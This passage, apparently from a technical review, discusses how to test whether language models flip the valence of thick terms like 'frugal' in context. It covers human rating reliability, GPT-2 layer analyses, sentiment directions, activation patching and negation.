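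The gap appeared in all six pairs, but individual words varied. For behaviour, "cruel" had the highest average of the thick terms at 8.05 and "honest" the lowest at 5.12. "Compassionate", at 6.60, was slightly harder to take back than "cowardly", at 6.45, so a word's polarity is only a rough guide to how hard it is to take back. "Frugal" was not tested.

People also disagreed a lot about "honest". The standard deviation of their answers was 3.07, compared with 2.58 for answers spread evenly over all nine points. Many people must have chosen answers near the ends of the scale, so the average doesn't mean that everyone found the sentence half contradictory.

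One explanation for why praise is easier to take back is that we can easily think of cases where a virtue is a fault, such as being honest when tact matters more. Participants might have been thinking of such cases when they took slightly longer over positive terms for behaviour, an average of 7.49 seconds against 6.60 for negative ones. However, the gap also appeared for character, and it's harder to think of why an honest character would be bad.

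Willemsen and Reuter also consider a social explanation. Criticism can damage someone's reputation, so people may be less willing to excuse a speaker who has called Amy rude. If so, the contradiction ratings for negative terms partly measure disapproval of the speaker. Willemsen and colleagues later described a use of positive moral terms in which the speaker is unimpressed by an act and conveys no praise. Calling it "considerate" to wipe the torturer's brow might be an example.

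In *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) found the same effect for thin terms such as "good" and "bad", and it persisted when they changed the sentences around the words. If a model's score for "frugal" moves more easily than its score for "cruel", researchers should therefore check whether the score for "good" also moves more easily than the score for "bad" before they attribute the difference to something specific to thick terms.

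*Thickness is more than affective valence* found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, or between moral, epistemic and aesthetic ones, and concludes that thick terms are a homogeneous class. Willemsen and Reuter, by contrast, had suggested that positive and negative terms might need separate theories. The studies differ in ways that could matter. Willemsen and Reuter used twelve English ethical adjectives with clear polarity, while the later study covered three languages, included words like "smart" and "tasty", and used other tasks besides taking back an evaluation. The later result also doesn't rule out a small difference. The polarity effect is probably real for common English moral adjectives, since it was about a point or more on a nine-point scale and appeared in every pair, but it may not extend to thick terms in general.

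This makes it risky to assume, when testing models, that positive terms will flip more easily. The experiments also tested removing praise rather than reversing it. Someone who says "Amy is friendly, but by that I am not saying something positive" only withdraws the praise, whereas the Master's critics use "frugal" to condemn. Praise might be easy to remove but hard to turn into criticism, and we can only find out by collecting ratings of terms in contexts that actually reverse them. The experimental sentences can't be reused for a left-to-right model, because the speaker takes back the evaluation after the thick term, too late to affect the model's representation of it.

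### Rater agreement as a ceiling

Human ratings contain random error, and even a perfect model can't predict it. Suppose each average rating is the sum of a true value, which we would get from an unlimited number of raters, and an unrelated error. The reliability R is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the true values. A model whose scores matched the true values exactly would then have this correlation with the ratings:

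r_max = √R

This is the ceiling for any correlation between the model and the ratings, though a correlation in a small sample can exceed it by chance. A correlation of 0.6 is mediocre if the ceiling is 0.98 but quite good if it's 0.71.

The suspense study gives a worked example. Delatorre and colleagues repeatedly split their 206 raters into two random halves, and the average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.93 for valence. That is the reliability of an average over 103 people. The standard way to convert it to another number of people is the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r₁ is the reliability of a single rater's answers:

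R_n = n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁)

Setting n = 103 and R_n = 0.93 gives r₁ ≈ 0.114. The table shows what this implies for other numbers of raters, assuming they are all equally good.

| Raters per word | Reliability | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 206 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With about eight raters, as in Mohammad's list, the suspense ratings would have had a ceiling of only 0.71. Mohammad got a correlation of 0.99 between halves of about four people each, but the tasks were very different. The Spanish students each imagined their own scenes, while Mohammad's raters had to predict the majority answer. Raters who all read the same sentence about the Master would probably agree more than the students did, but researchers would need a pilot study to find out how many raters they need.

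The ceiling can be much lower for shifts than for the ratings themselves. A shift is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the errors of both. If the ratings in two contexts have the same spread, the same reliability R and unrelated errors, and correlate at c across words, the reliability of the differences is

R_diff = (R − c) / (1 − c)

For example, if R is 0.9 and c is 0.8, because words that are positive in one context are mostly positive in the other, then R_diff is 0.5 and the ceiling falls from 0.95 to 0.71. If the second set of sentences reverses the evaluation of enough words to bring c to 0, R_diff stays at 0.9. Sentences that clearly reverse a word's evaluation are therefore better both for measuring shifts and for finding flips.

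Raters can agree closely while answering the wrong question. If they all rated how pleasant the sentence was, rather than the valence of the word in it, their ratings could be very reliable, and a model whose vector for "frugal" merely reflected the sentence's tone would come close to the ceiling.

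## GPT-2 on words in matching and clashing sentences

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, ran the early experiment closest to the test on "frugal". They put words into sentences whose tone matched or clashed with each word's usual valence (how pleasant people rated it), took the words' vectors from every layer of GPT-2, and checked how well those vectors still agreed with the ratings. They weren't looking for polarity flips, and their method would have missed them. But their results affect several choices in the test, including which layer to use and how to order the words in a sentence.

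### The association score

VAST stands for Valence-Assessing Semantics Test. It scores a word by comparing its vector w with the vectors of 25 pleasant words (the set A) and 25 unpleasant ones (the set B):

d(w) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / [standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each set has two words. The cosine similarities of w are 0.6 and 0.4 with the pleasant words and 0.3 and 0.1 with the unpleasant ones. The means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so d(w) is about 1.4.

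This is a close relative of the valence score. Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so if we first scale every vector to length 1, the top of the fraction becomes

w·(ā − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the average pleasant and unpleasant vectors. That is a projection onto a direction learned from seed words. The bottom of the fraction is always positive, so it can't change the sign. The main difference is that VAST subtracts no zero point m, and an offset shared by all the vectors in a layer could therefore give most words the same sign.

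This matters less for Wolfe and Caliskan than it would for us. They wanted to know whether words that people rate higher also get higher values of d, so they computed the correlation between d and the ratings across a list of words. This correlation, computed separately for each layer, is the VAST score.

VAST uses three lists of words rated for pleasantness. Students rated the 399 words in the Bellezza list from 1 to 5 and the 1,034 words in ANEW from 1 to 9. The third list, by Warriner and colleagues, has 13,915 words. VAST scores are usually highest on the Bellezza list, which consists mostly of very pleasant and very unpleasant words. Each list gives a word one rating, whatever sentence it appears in.

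### The four settings

In the bleached setting, every word appears in "This is WORD", which has almost no tone of its own. In the random setting, each word appears in a context taken from Reddit. The other two settings use templates that depend on the word's rating.

| Word's rating (1–9) | Aligned template | Misaligned template |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.49 | It is very unpleasant to think of WORD | It is very pleasant to think of WORD |
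| 2.5–3.99 | It is unpleasant to think of WORD | It is pleasant to think of WORD |
| 4.0–5.99 | It is neither pleasant nor unpleasant to think of WORD | The same |
| 6.0–7.49 | It is pleasant to think of WORD | It is unpleasant to think of WORD |
| 7.5–9.0 | It is very pleasant to think of WORD | It is very unpleasant to think of WORD |

The words in A and B appear in the same setting as the word being scored, except in the misaligned setting, where they keep their aligned templates. For example, GPT-2 processes "murder" after the word "pleasant", and VAST compares its representation with those of pleasant words that came after "pleasant" and unpleasant words that came after "unpleasant".

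### Results by layer

In layer 8, the scores for the random, bleached and misaligned settings were within 0.01 of each other on all three lists. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that this layer best represents the word itself, and that context takes over in the layers above. These are the correlations for the Bellezza list in the last two layers:

| Setting | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 12 after removing eight components |
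|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Bleached | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Misaligned | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Context probably has some effect in layer 8 too. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed two components from that layer's vectors (explained below), the score was 0.87 in the bleached setting and 0.90 in the aligned one. Two settings can also have the same correlation even if individual words' vectors have moved, as long as the movements don't disturb the overall pattern.

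Layer 8 represents "frugal" best, but it is a bad place to look for a flip in polarity if context has little effect there. The upper layers have the opposite problem, because they are the most likely to contain the tone of the sentence. This is another reason to compute the score in several layers.

GPT-2 is also an old, small model, and its layer 8 has no obvious counterpart in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, reports valence correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 two-thirds of the way through the layers of six Gemma 2 models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* describes one model in which valence emerges only past the midpoint and another in which it peaks before the midpoint and then nearly disappears.

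### Large entries that hide valence

The collapse in layer 12 happened even in the aligned setting, so clashing context can't be the cause. Wolfe and Caliskan traced it to 8 of the 768 entries in each vector, which make up more than 80% of the vector's magnitude.

A large entry that words share can hide their difference in valence when they are compared by cosine similarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good word has the vector (100, 1) and a bad word has (100, −1), where the second entry is valence. Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, but without the first entry it is −1. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each entry contributes to the average cosine similarity between random words. In GPT-2's layer 12, one entry contributed 76% and the top three contributed 97%. In layer 11, the top three contributed 81%.

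The valence score uses a projection instead of cosine similarity, and it subtracts m, which removes the constant part of the large entries. But these entries also vary a lot from word to word, and the subtraction doesn't remove that variation. If v has even a small component along one of them, an irrelevant difference between two sentences could change the score more than a change in evaluation would.

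Wolfe and Caliskan corrected for this with principal components, which are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The method subtracts the mean vector m and then removes the part of each vector that lies along the top K components u₁, …, u_K, each of length 1:

h′ = (h − m) − Σ_k [(h − m)·u_k] u_k

Removing eight components raised the bleached score in layer 12 from 0.32 to 0.76. In XLNet, another left-to-right model in the study, removing five components raised the top-layer score from 0.56 to 0.76, and most of the gain came from removing the first one. The top layer therefore already contained the valence information before the components were removed.

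The components they removed help predict the next word. In GPT-2, the top eight components of one word's vector predicted whether the next word was a noun slightly better than the rest of the vector did. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between four and a few dozen unusually large entries in the last layer of each of eight newer models. In most of the models, these entries raise the probability of common words such as "the". Since the last layer is used to predict the next word, a low valence score there could partly reflect the model's predictions for the word after "frugal".

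Removing components can also remove valence. If researchers compute the components from test sentences, half of which praise and half of which criticise, valence may be one of the main differences between those sentences. Hollowell avoids this by computing the components from 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. The number of components removed can also affect the result, as Wolfe and Caliskan found when they used the same vectors to measure social biases. Researchers should therefore choose this number before they see any scores for "frugal", and apply the same correction to every sentence and to the words from which they learn v.

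Subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation is simpler and doesn't require choosing a number of components. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity.

### Words split into pieces

GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 8,421 of the words on the Warriner list whole and splits the other 5,494. Wolfe and Caliskan compared equal numbers of both in random contexts. Whole words had their highest VAST score, 0.70, at layer 0, before the model had used any context. Split words peaked at 0.46, at layer 8. For split words, the vector at the last piece worked better than an average over the pieces.

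Split words are also rarer, and the comparison didn't control for that, so GPT-2 may have learned less about them. But the peak probably comes late partly because GPT-2 needs some layers to reassemble a split word. Busigin and Pinter (2026, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*) studied this by splitting words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They then swapped vectors between runs of the model to find the layer by which the last piece had most of the information needed to recover the whole word.

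| Model | Two pieces | Three or four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large and XL | Layer 7 | Layers 13 to 17 |
| Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B | Layer 2 | Layers 4 to 5 |

Busigin and Pinter think the newer models are faster because they represent the distance between two tokens, whereas GPT-2 represents each token's absolute position and has to compute the distance. They didn't test the 12-layer GPT-2, but slow reassembly in that model would fit the peak at layer 8.

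A model can also fail to reassemble a split word. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", Llama-2-7B predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A valence score taken from that position would be a poor measure of the valence of "advanced".

If the tokenizer splits a thick term, researchers should disregard the lowest layers and take the vector at the term's last piece, where *From Tokens to Words* (2024) locates the representation of the whole word. It is easier to choose thick terms, comparison words and anchor words that the tokenizer keeps whole. Otherwise, a difference between "frugal" and "Danish" could come from the number of pieces.

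### Why the correlation can't reveal a flip

In layer 11, clashing templates lowered the VAST score from 0.76 to 0.55. This drop doesn't show that any words changed polarity, because a correlation can fall without any flips, just as a high correlation can hide them. The example below uses invented numbers. In a neutral sentence, the model's scores for four words match their human ratings exactly, and in a new context the scores could change in two ways.

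| Word | Human rating and neutral score | New scores, case 1 | New scores, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacation | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| frugal | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| careless | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| murder | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Correlation with ratings | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The correlation hardly falls in case 1, where "frugal" flips, but falls a lot in case 2, where no word flips. With 399 words instead of four, a single flip would have almost no visible effect on the correlation.

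High scores don't show whether a word's polarity changes with context either. Wolfe and Caliskan cite correlations of up to 0.88 for static embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. Their best result for GPT-2 was only slightly higher, at 0.90.

The list has only the usual rating for "frugal", so GPT-2's VAST score would go down if it correctly gave the word a negative score in the sentence about the Master's hospitality. A mistake would count against the model equally, so distinguishing it from a correct reversal requires contextual ratings.

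### "Pleasant" in the templates

The misaligned templates don't reverse a word's evaluation. "It is very pleasant to think of murder" suggests that the speaker is a sadist, like one of the possible speakers of Hare's remark about cruelty and fun, but it doesn't turn "murder" into praise. A model that understood the sentence would probably still represent murder as bad, so if the score for "murder" rises, the most likely reason is that attention added information from "pleasant" to its vector.

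A rough calculation suggests that leaked tone alone could produce most of the differences in the cleaned top layer. Suppose a word's score is

r + kt + noise

where r is its usual valence, t is the tone of the template, and k is the share of that tone that leaks into the word's vector. The templates follow the ratings, so t is roughly r in the aligned setting, 0 in the bleached setting and −r in the misaligned one. If n is the size of the noise relative to the spread of r, the correlations with r are:

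Aligned: (1 + k) / √((1 + k)² + n²)

Bleached: 1 / √(1 + n²)

Misaligned: (1 − k) / √((1 − k)² + n²)

The bleached score of 0.76 gives n ≈ 0.86. With k = 0.4, the formulas predict 0.85 for the aligned setting and 0.57 for the misaligned one. The actual scores were 0.85 and 0.54. The calculation holds each word's own valence fixed. Clashing templates only shrink each word's score to 60% of its neutral value, so no word changes sign except through noise.

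Simple leakage of this kind fits the layer 11 results less well, since the aligned templates raised the score there by only 0.01, so it can't be the full explanation. But it is a serious alternative to any explanation based on reversed evaluations, especially since the seed words for the direction appeared with the same adjectives. The direction may partly separate sentences containing "pleasant" from sentences containing "unpleasant".

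VAST can't separate the two explanations, because each word's rating determines its template. Researchers would have to put many words into the same templates to measure what a template adds by itself. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues used this kind of design for grammar in *Everyone Was Right* (2026). They collected words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and separated what being a verb adds to every word from what is specific to "walk" as a verb. Comparison words such as "Danish" would similarly help separate what a template adds to every word from what is specific to "frugal" in that template. The test also needs new templates, since "It is pleasant to think of frugal" isn't grammatical.

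### The deciding context has to come first

Every VAST template except the Reddit contexts ends with the target word, which suits a left-to-right model, where nothing after a word can affect its vector. A larger model with more layers has the same limitation, because each layer combines only vectors from that word and the words before it. If two test sentences differ only after "frugal", the valence shift will be exactly zero, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model represents the word the same way in praise and criticism.

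The same limitation may have affected VAST's random setting. Words that came after the target word in a Reddit context had no influence on its vector, which could be one reason the random score in layer 11 was so close to the bleached one.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, suggest giving the model the sentence twice and taking the vectors from the second copy, which can draw on the whole of the first. They tested this on Mistral-7B with sentences that began identically. In the second copy, the vectors for the shared beginning were usually more similar when the endings meant the same thing than when they didn't. With this method, researchers could use sentences where the context comes after the thick term, such as "She was so frugal that the guests went home hungry", or sentences from real texts that they don't want to rewrite.

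However, the second "frugal" can draw directly on "hungry", so the method gives the tone of "hungry" another way to leak into the representation of "frugal". The model is also told to repeat or rewrite the sentence, which is an unusual setting for a complaint about a host, and human raters would normally read the sentence only once. Sentences that put the deciding context first are therefore a better main test, with repetition kept for a secondary check.

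Two-way models such as BERT and RoBERTa avoid the problem, but researchers need to choose layers for them separately. In RoBERTa, the VAST settings diverged from the first layer and never converged as they did over a stretch of GPT-2's layers. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2, a left-to-right model with 32 layers, best distinguished a word's meanings around layers 6 to 8. It adds that later layers are typically more informative in two-way models.

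Researchers can also check the test itself by moving the deciding context. In a two-way model, they can put the clause about hospitality before "frugal" in one version and after it in another, and see whether the score falls in both. In a left-to-right model, two sentences that differ only after "frugal" must have the same score, apart from rounding. If they don't, the researchers have probably taken the vector from the wrong position.

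## Negated words in GPT-2 and a single sentiment direction

Wolfe and Caliskan's correlations couldn't show whether any one word had changed sign. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) followed individual words through the 12 layers of GPT-2 and found that the sentiment score of a negated word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", usually changes sign between an early layer and a late one. This is an early demonstration that a flip can happen inside a model, although negation differs in important ways from what happens to "frugal".

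### Five ways to learn the direction

The training sentences were short invented reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion ...". In each review, the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. Tigges and colleagues used five methods to learn a direction in each layer from the vectors at the adjectives.

| Method | How it finds the direction |
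|---|---|
| Mean difference | Subtract the average vector of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones |
| 2-means clustering | Sort the vectors into two groups by closeness, ignoring the labels, and subtract one group's centre from the other's |
| Logistic regression | Find the weights w that best predict the labels through P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h)), then scale w to length 1 |
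| First principal component | Take the line along which the vectors vary most, ignoring the labels |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Adjust the direction until swapping the vectors' components along it changes the model's next-word predictions as much as possible |

The two methods that ignore the labels find sentiment only if it is the main difference among the adjectives. It apparently was, because all five methods found similar directions. In GPT-2's first layer, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 (clustering and DAS) to 0.99 (mean difference and logistic regression), while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of the same direction.

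Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.73 are about 43 degrees apart, so two methods can give the same word scores with opposite signs. Suppose one direction is (1, 0) and the other is (0.73, 0.68). With zero at the origin, a word with the vector (1, −2) scores +1 on the first and about −0.6 on the second. A flip in the score for "frugal" would be more convincing if it appeared with several methods.

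All five methods also used the same adjectives, so their agreement doesn't show whether other adjectives would have given the same direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) runs a similar check for sentiment by repeatedly splitting the topics of its training messages into two halves, learning a direction from each half, and comparing the two directions. Researchers could split the adjectives in the same way.

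"Sentiment" in this work mixes the two kinds of valence. The training adjectives include "excellent" and "inferior", which are evaluative, but also "cheerful" and "depressing", which are closer to pleasantness. The negative adjectives held back for testing include "lazy", a thick term.

### How "doubt" became positive

Tigges and colleagues made 27 examples for the negation test and compared the score at the negated word in layers 1 and 10. Words like "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" start out negative and become positive after a few layers.

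| Method | Share flipped | Number of examples | Median size of flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 78% | 21 | 44% |
| Mean difference | 89% | 24 | 45% |
| 2-means clustering | 96% | 26 | 69% |
| DAS | 96% | 26 | 107% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 27 | 86% |

The size of a flip is "centered around the mean activation", so the zero point was apparently a mean score. It is unclear from this description which words were averaged, or whether each layer had its own mean. The choice of mean could matter for the words that moved least. When Tigges and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label words from ordinary web text, the neutral words filled a wide band in the middle of the scores, so a word that just crosses the mean may have become neutral rather than positive.

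Tigges and colleagues compared two layers for the same sentence, whereas the test for "frugal" compares two sentences at the same layer. At least for the clustering method, they learned the direction after the first layer and applied it unchanged to later layers, which is possible because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Since the direction was fixed, a change in it can't have caused the flips.

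But the vectors may all drift along that direction from layer to layer. To use invented numbers, the score for "doubt" might rise from −2 to +1 in "Don't doubt it" and from −2 to +0.5 in "I always doubt it". Most of the change would then have nothing to do with negation. Subtracting each layer's mean would remove drift that all words share, but not drift that affects only negative words. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that some newer models process bad outcomes in early layers and good ones in middle to late layers. That result comes from interventions on whole prompts, but it is another reason not to assume that scores from different layers are comparable.

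Drift probably doesn't explain everything, because the sample text includes both "I don't like you" and "Don't doubt it", and a drift shared by all words can't lower the score for "like" while raising the score for "doubt". (One illustration used three sentences in a single prompt, but running them separately gave a very similar pattern.) The simplest control would still be to score the same word without the negation at the same layer.

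*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same model, is consistent with this timing. It used 12,000 pairs of plain and negated sentences and found that the attention components with the most influence on negation were mainly in layers 4 to 6. The study measured next-word probabilities rather than valence, and disabling those components had the opposite effect on an outside dataset, so the evidence for where the components are is stronger than the evidence for what they do.

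### Patching along the direction

A score can follow sentiment closely even if the model never uses that part of the vector. To find out whether GPT-2 and the related Pythia models do use it, Tigges and colleagues intervened. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies a vector from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. Their version copies only the component along the direction. If v has length 1 and the vectors from the two runs are h_A and h_B, the patched vector is

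h′ = h_A − (h_A·v)v + (h_B·v)v

The earlier invented example shows what this does. The vector for "frugal" was (4, 3) in the sentence about the house and (3, 0) in the sentence about the hungry guests, and v scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). The components along v are 4.8 and 1.8, so patching the second into the first gives

(4, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 0.6)

This vector takes its valence score, −1, from the guests sentence and everything else from the house sentence. If the model then continues the text differently, the component along v must have caused the change.

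Tigges and colleagues patched Pythia-1.4b on versions of the invented reviews with new adjectives and on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews. They measured how far patching moved the gap between the model's scores for positive and negative next words toward the gap for the other input, and how often it reversed the prediction.

| Direction | Invented reviews: gap moved | Invented reviews: reversed | Real reviews: gap moved | Real reviews: reversed |
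|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| 2-means clustering | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the model clearly uses something along the learned directions. But the results are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best layer for that method, and the real reviews included only ones the model already classified correctly. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to change predictions, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. It still did best on the real reviews, which it hadn't trained on. The share of reversals on those reviews fell from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4%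 with three, so the extra dimensions didn't capture anything about sentiment that carried over.

Directions learned from the invented reviews worked best on real ones near the middle of the model. Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simpler test in GPT-2, where they learned clusters from adjectives and used them to sort adverbs in sentences like "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination". Accuracy was 50.0% (chance) at layer 0, 84.2% at layer 6 and 31.6% at layer 12. At layer 12, the clusters sorted even new adjectives with only 33.3% accuracy. Clustering splits vectors along whatever varies most, which at that layer may be the large entries that also kept Wolfe and Caliskan from detecting valence. A direction for "frugal" should therefore come from the layer where researchers will use it, or at least from a middle layer, and not only from layer 1.

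The same kind of patching could be a follow-up test for "frugal". Researchers would patch the component from the hospitality sentence into the debts sentence, only at "frugal", and have the model complete "Overall, the fellows thought the Master was very". A less favourable completion would show that the model uses the valence stored at that position. It wouldn't show where that valence came from, because tone picked up from the rest of the sentence could have the same effect.

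### Sentiment stored at commas and names

GPT-2 and Pythia also store sentiment at words that have none themselves. In the invented reviews, two attention components in layer 7 of GPT-2 add sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the vector for the second "movie". Components in later layers then use this stored sentiment to predict the next word.

Pythia-2.8b relies more heavily on sentiment copied to commas in a harder task. The prompts say that John hates parties and avoids them, that Mary loves parties and joins them, and that both have received an invitation to a gala. The model must complete "John feels very" with a word like "nervous" or "excited". Tigges and colleagues swapped in information from a version with the preferences reversed. Doing this only at the commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 37%, compared with 38% when they did it only at the words before the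 commas. The model also copied sentiment to the second "John" and to "feels".

The punctuation mattered more when the preferences were further from the rest of the story. Swapping the periods had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them when nothing separated the preferences from the rest of the story, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference.

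Real film reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues started with reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so its accuracy was 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the DAS direction from every position in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 76% of the margin above chance. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of that margin. The commas therefore accounted for nearly half of the effect, even though the reviews had not been written to place them at the end of emotional phrases.

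A comma has no valence, so a negative score at a comma must reflect the text before it. The score at "frugal" could also reflect the preceding text rather than the word itself. This may be more likely in test sentences for left-to-right models, because these sentences put the target at the end, after all the context that a model might summarise. The sentence "Dispensing hospitality is the Master's main job, and this Master is frugal" also has a comma before the target and a repeated noun, "Master", much like the second "John".

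Researchers should therefore also score the comma and the second "Master". If these positions already score negative, the negative score at "frugal" may have leaked from them. Such simple leakage is less likely if they score positive or neutral.

### How much sentiment lies along one direction

Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific ones. Newer work supports the second possibility. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) described the same events with good and bad outcomes in eight styles, including formal, casual and child-friendly. For each pair, they subtracted the negative text's vector from the positive text's vector in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

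When these differences were averaged over many events, a direction learned from one set of events matched the averages for new events with a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98. For a single pair of texts, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and intended reader. The direction matched the averages more closely because differences peculiar to one text cancel out in an average.

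These vectors represent whole texts, but a similar problem could affect a single word like "frugal". In a typical pair, the part of the difference perpendicular to the direction was 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as the part along it. If v is slightly wrong, some of that larger part gets into the score, and a complaint could score as more negative just because it is more formal than its partner. Researchers should use many pairs and match the style of the two sentences in each.

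Removing a direction also doesn't remove all the information about sentiment. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed a valence direction from the vectors of the model Qwen3-4B and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy measure (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.907, compared with 0.909 before the removal. This is compatible with the 76% loss in Pythia because the tests measure different things. Pythia had to rely on the processing it already had, while the new classifier could use sentiment information from anywhere in the vector. A model can rely heavily on one direction even when others contain much of the same information.

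A positive score for "frugal" in a critical context is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the criticism, because the criticism could be encoded elsewhere in the vector. Researchers could check by training a classifier on whole vectors from other words used to praise and criticise.

### "Not" and the Master's job

GPT-2 has a neuron (a single unit in the small networks between attention steps) that responds to "hesitate" after a negation, and another that responds to negative words after contractions like "didn't". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies explicit cues such as "not" and "cannot" in larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention copies information about the cue to the negated phrase, where a simple classifier can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Around layer 14, attention also adds information about what the phrase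 means once negated, such as "solid" for "not gas", to the position where the model makes its prediction.

Copying "not" isn't enough to reverse valence. If "not" added the same amount b to every word's score, the result would be

s(not w) = s(w) + b

b would have to be more than 2 to flip "doubt" from −2 to a positive score, but less than −2 to flip "like" from +2 to a negative score, so the model has to combine the cue with the particular word, as the "hesitate" neuron does. Reversing "frugal" also requires a combination, but no single word like "not" signals the reversal. The model has to infer that the Master's job is to entertain guests, that guests expect generosity, and that frugality makes that job harder. A model could handle every negation correctly and still fail to make this inference.

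Negation also differs from the "frugal" case because it reverses the valence of a phrase without changing the evaluation the word conveys. Someone who says "She isn't cruel" defends her by denying that the word applies, but still treats cruelty as bad. The Master's critics, by contrast, think that "frugal" does apply and use it to criticise. The flips in GPT-2 therefore suggest that the vector at a word can represent the valence of a phrase, which is another reason not to read that vector as being only about the word.

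Negation is still a useful positive control. If a method can't detect a flip in "Don't doubt it", its failure to find one for "frugal" is little evidence that the word's polarity stays the same. Researchers could also add "not" to the test sentences. The ratings below are guesses about the whole phrase, on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Context | This Master is frugal | This Master is not frugal | Effect of "not" |
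|---|---|---|---|
| Paying off debts is the Master's main job | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Dispensing hospitality is the Master's main job | −2 | +1 | +3 |

If the model always represents "frugal" as positive, "not" should lower the score in both contexts. If it represents "frugal" as a criticism in the hospitality sentence, "not" should raise the score there. A tone that adds the same amount to the scores for "frugal" and "not frugal" can't produce this reversal, because it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

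This check requires the model to handle "not" properly, and recent models often fail to do so in their answers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that models that had answered the original question correctly repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. These are odd questions, and a wrong answer doesn't mean the model ignored the negation internally. The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested preferred the right completion for only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, yet adding the negation shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore check negation in the vectors, with words such as "doubt" and "like", before they use "not" to test "frugal".

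## Directions built from words in context, and which kind of "good" they track

Tigges and colleagues learned their sentiment direction from adjectives in a single film-review template. In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) instead used adjectives in ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which is closer to what a test on "frugal" needs. They built hundreds of directions, called semantic axes, from the vectors of the bidirectional model BERT, each running between two opposites such as lovable and detestable.

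### Sentences that fit only one of two opposites

The opposites came from WordNet, a database of synonyms and antonyms. If l₁, …, lₙ are vectors of adjectives at one end and r₁, …, rₘ are vectors of adjectives at the other, the axis is

V = (1/n) Σ l_i − (1/m) Σ r_j

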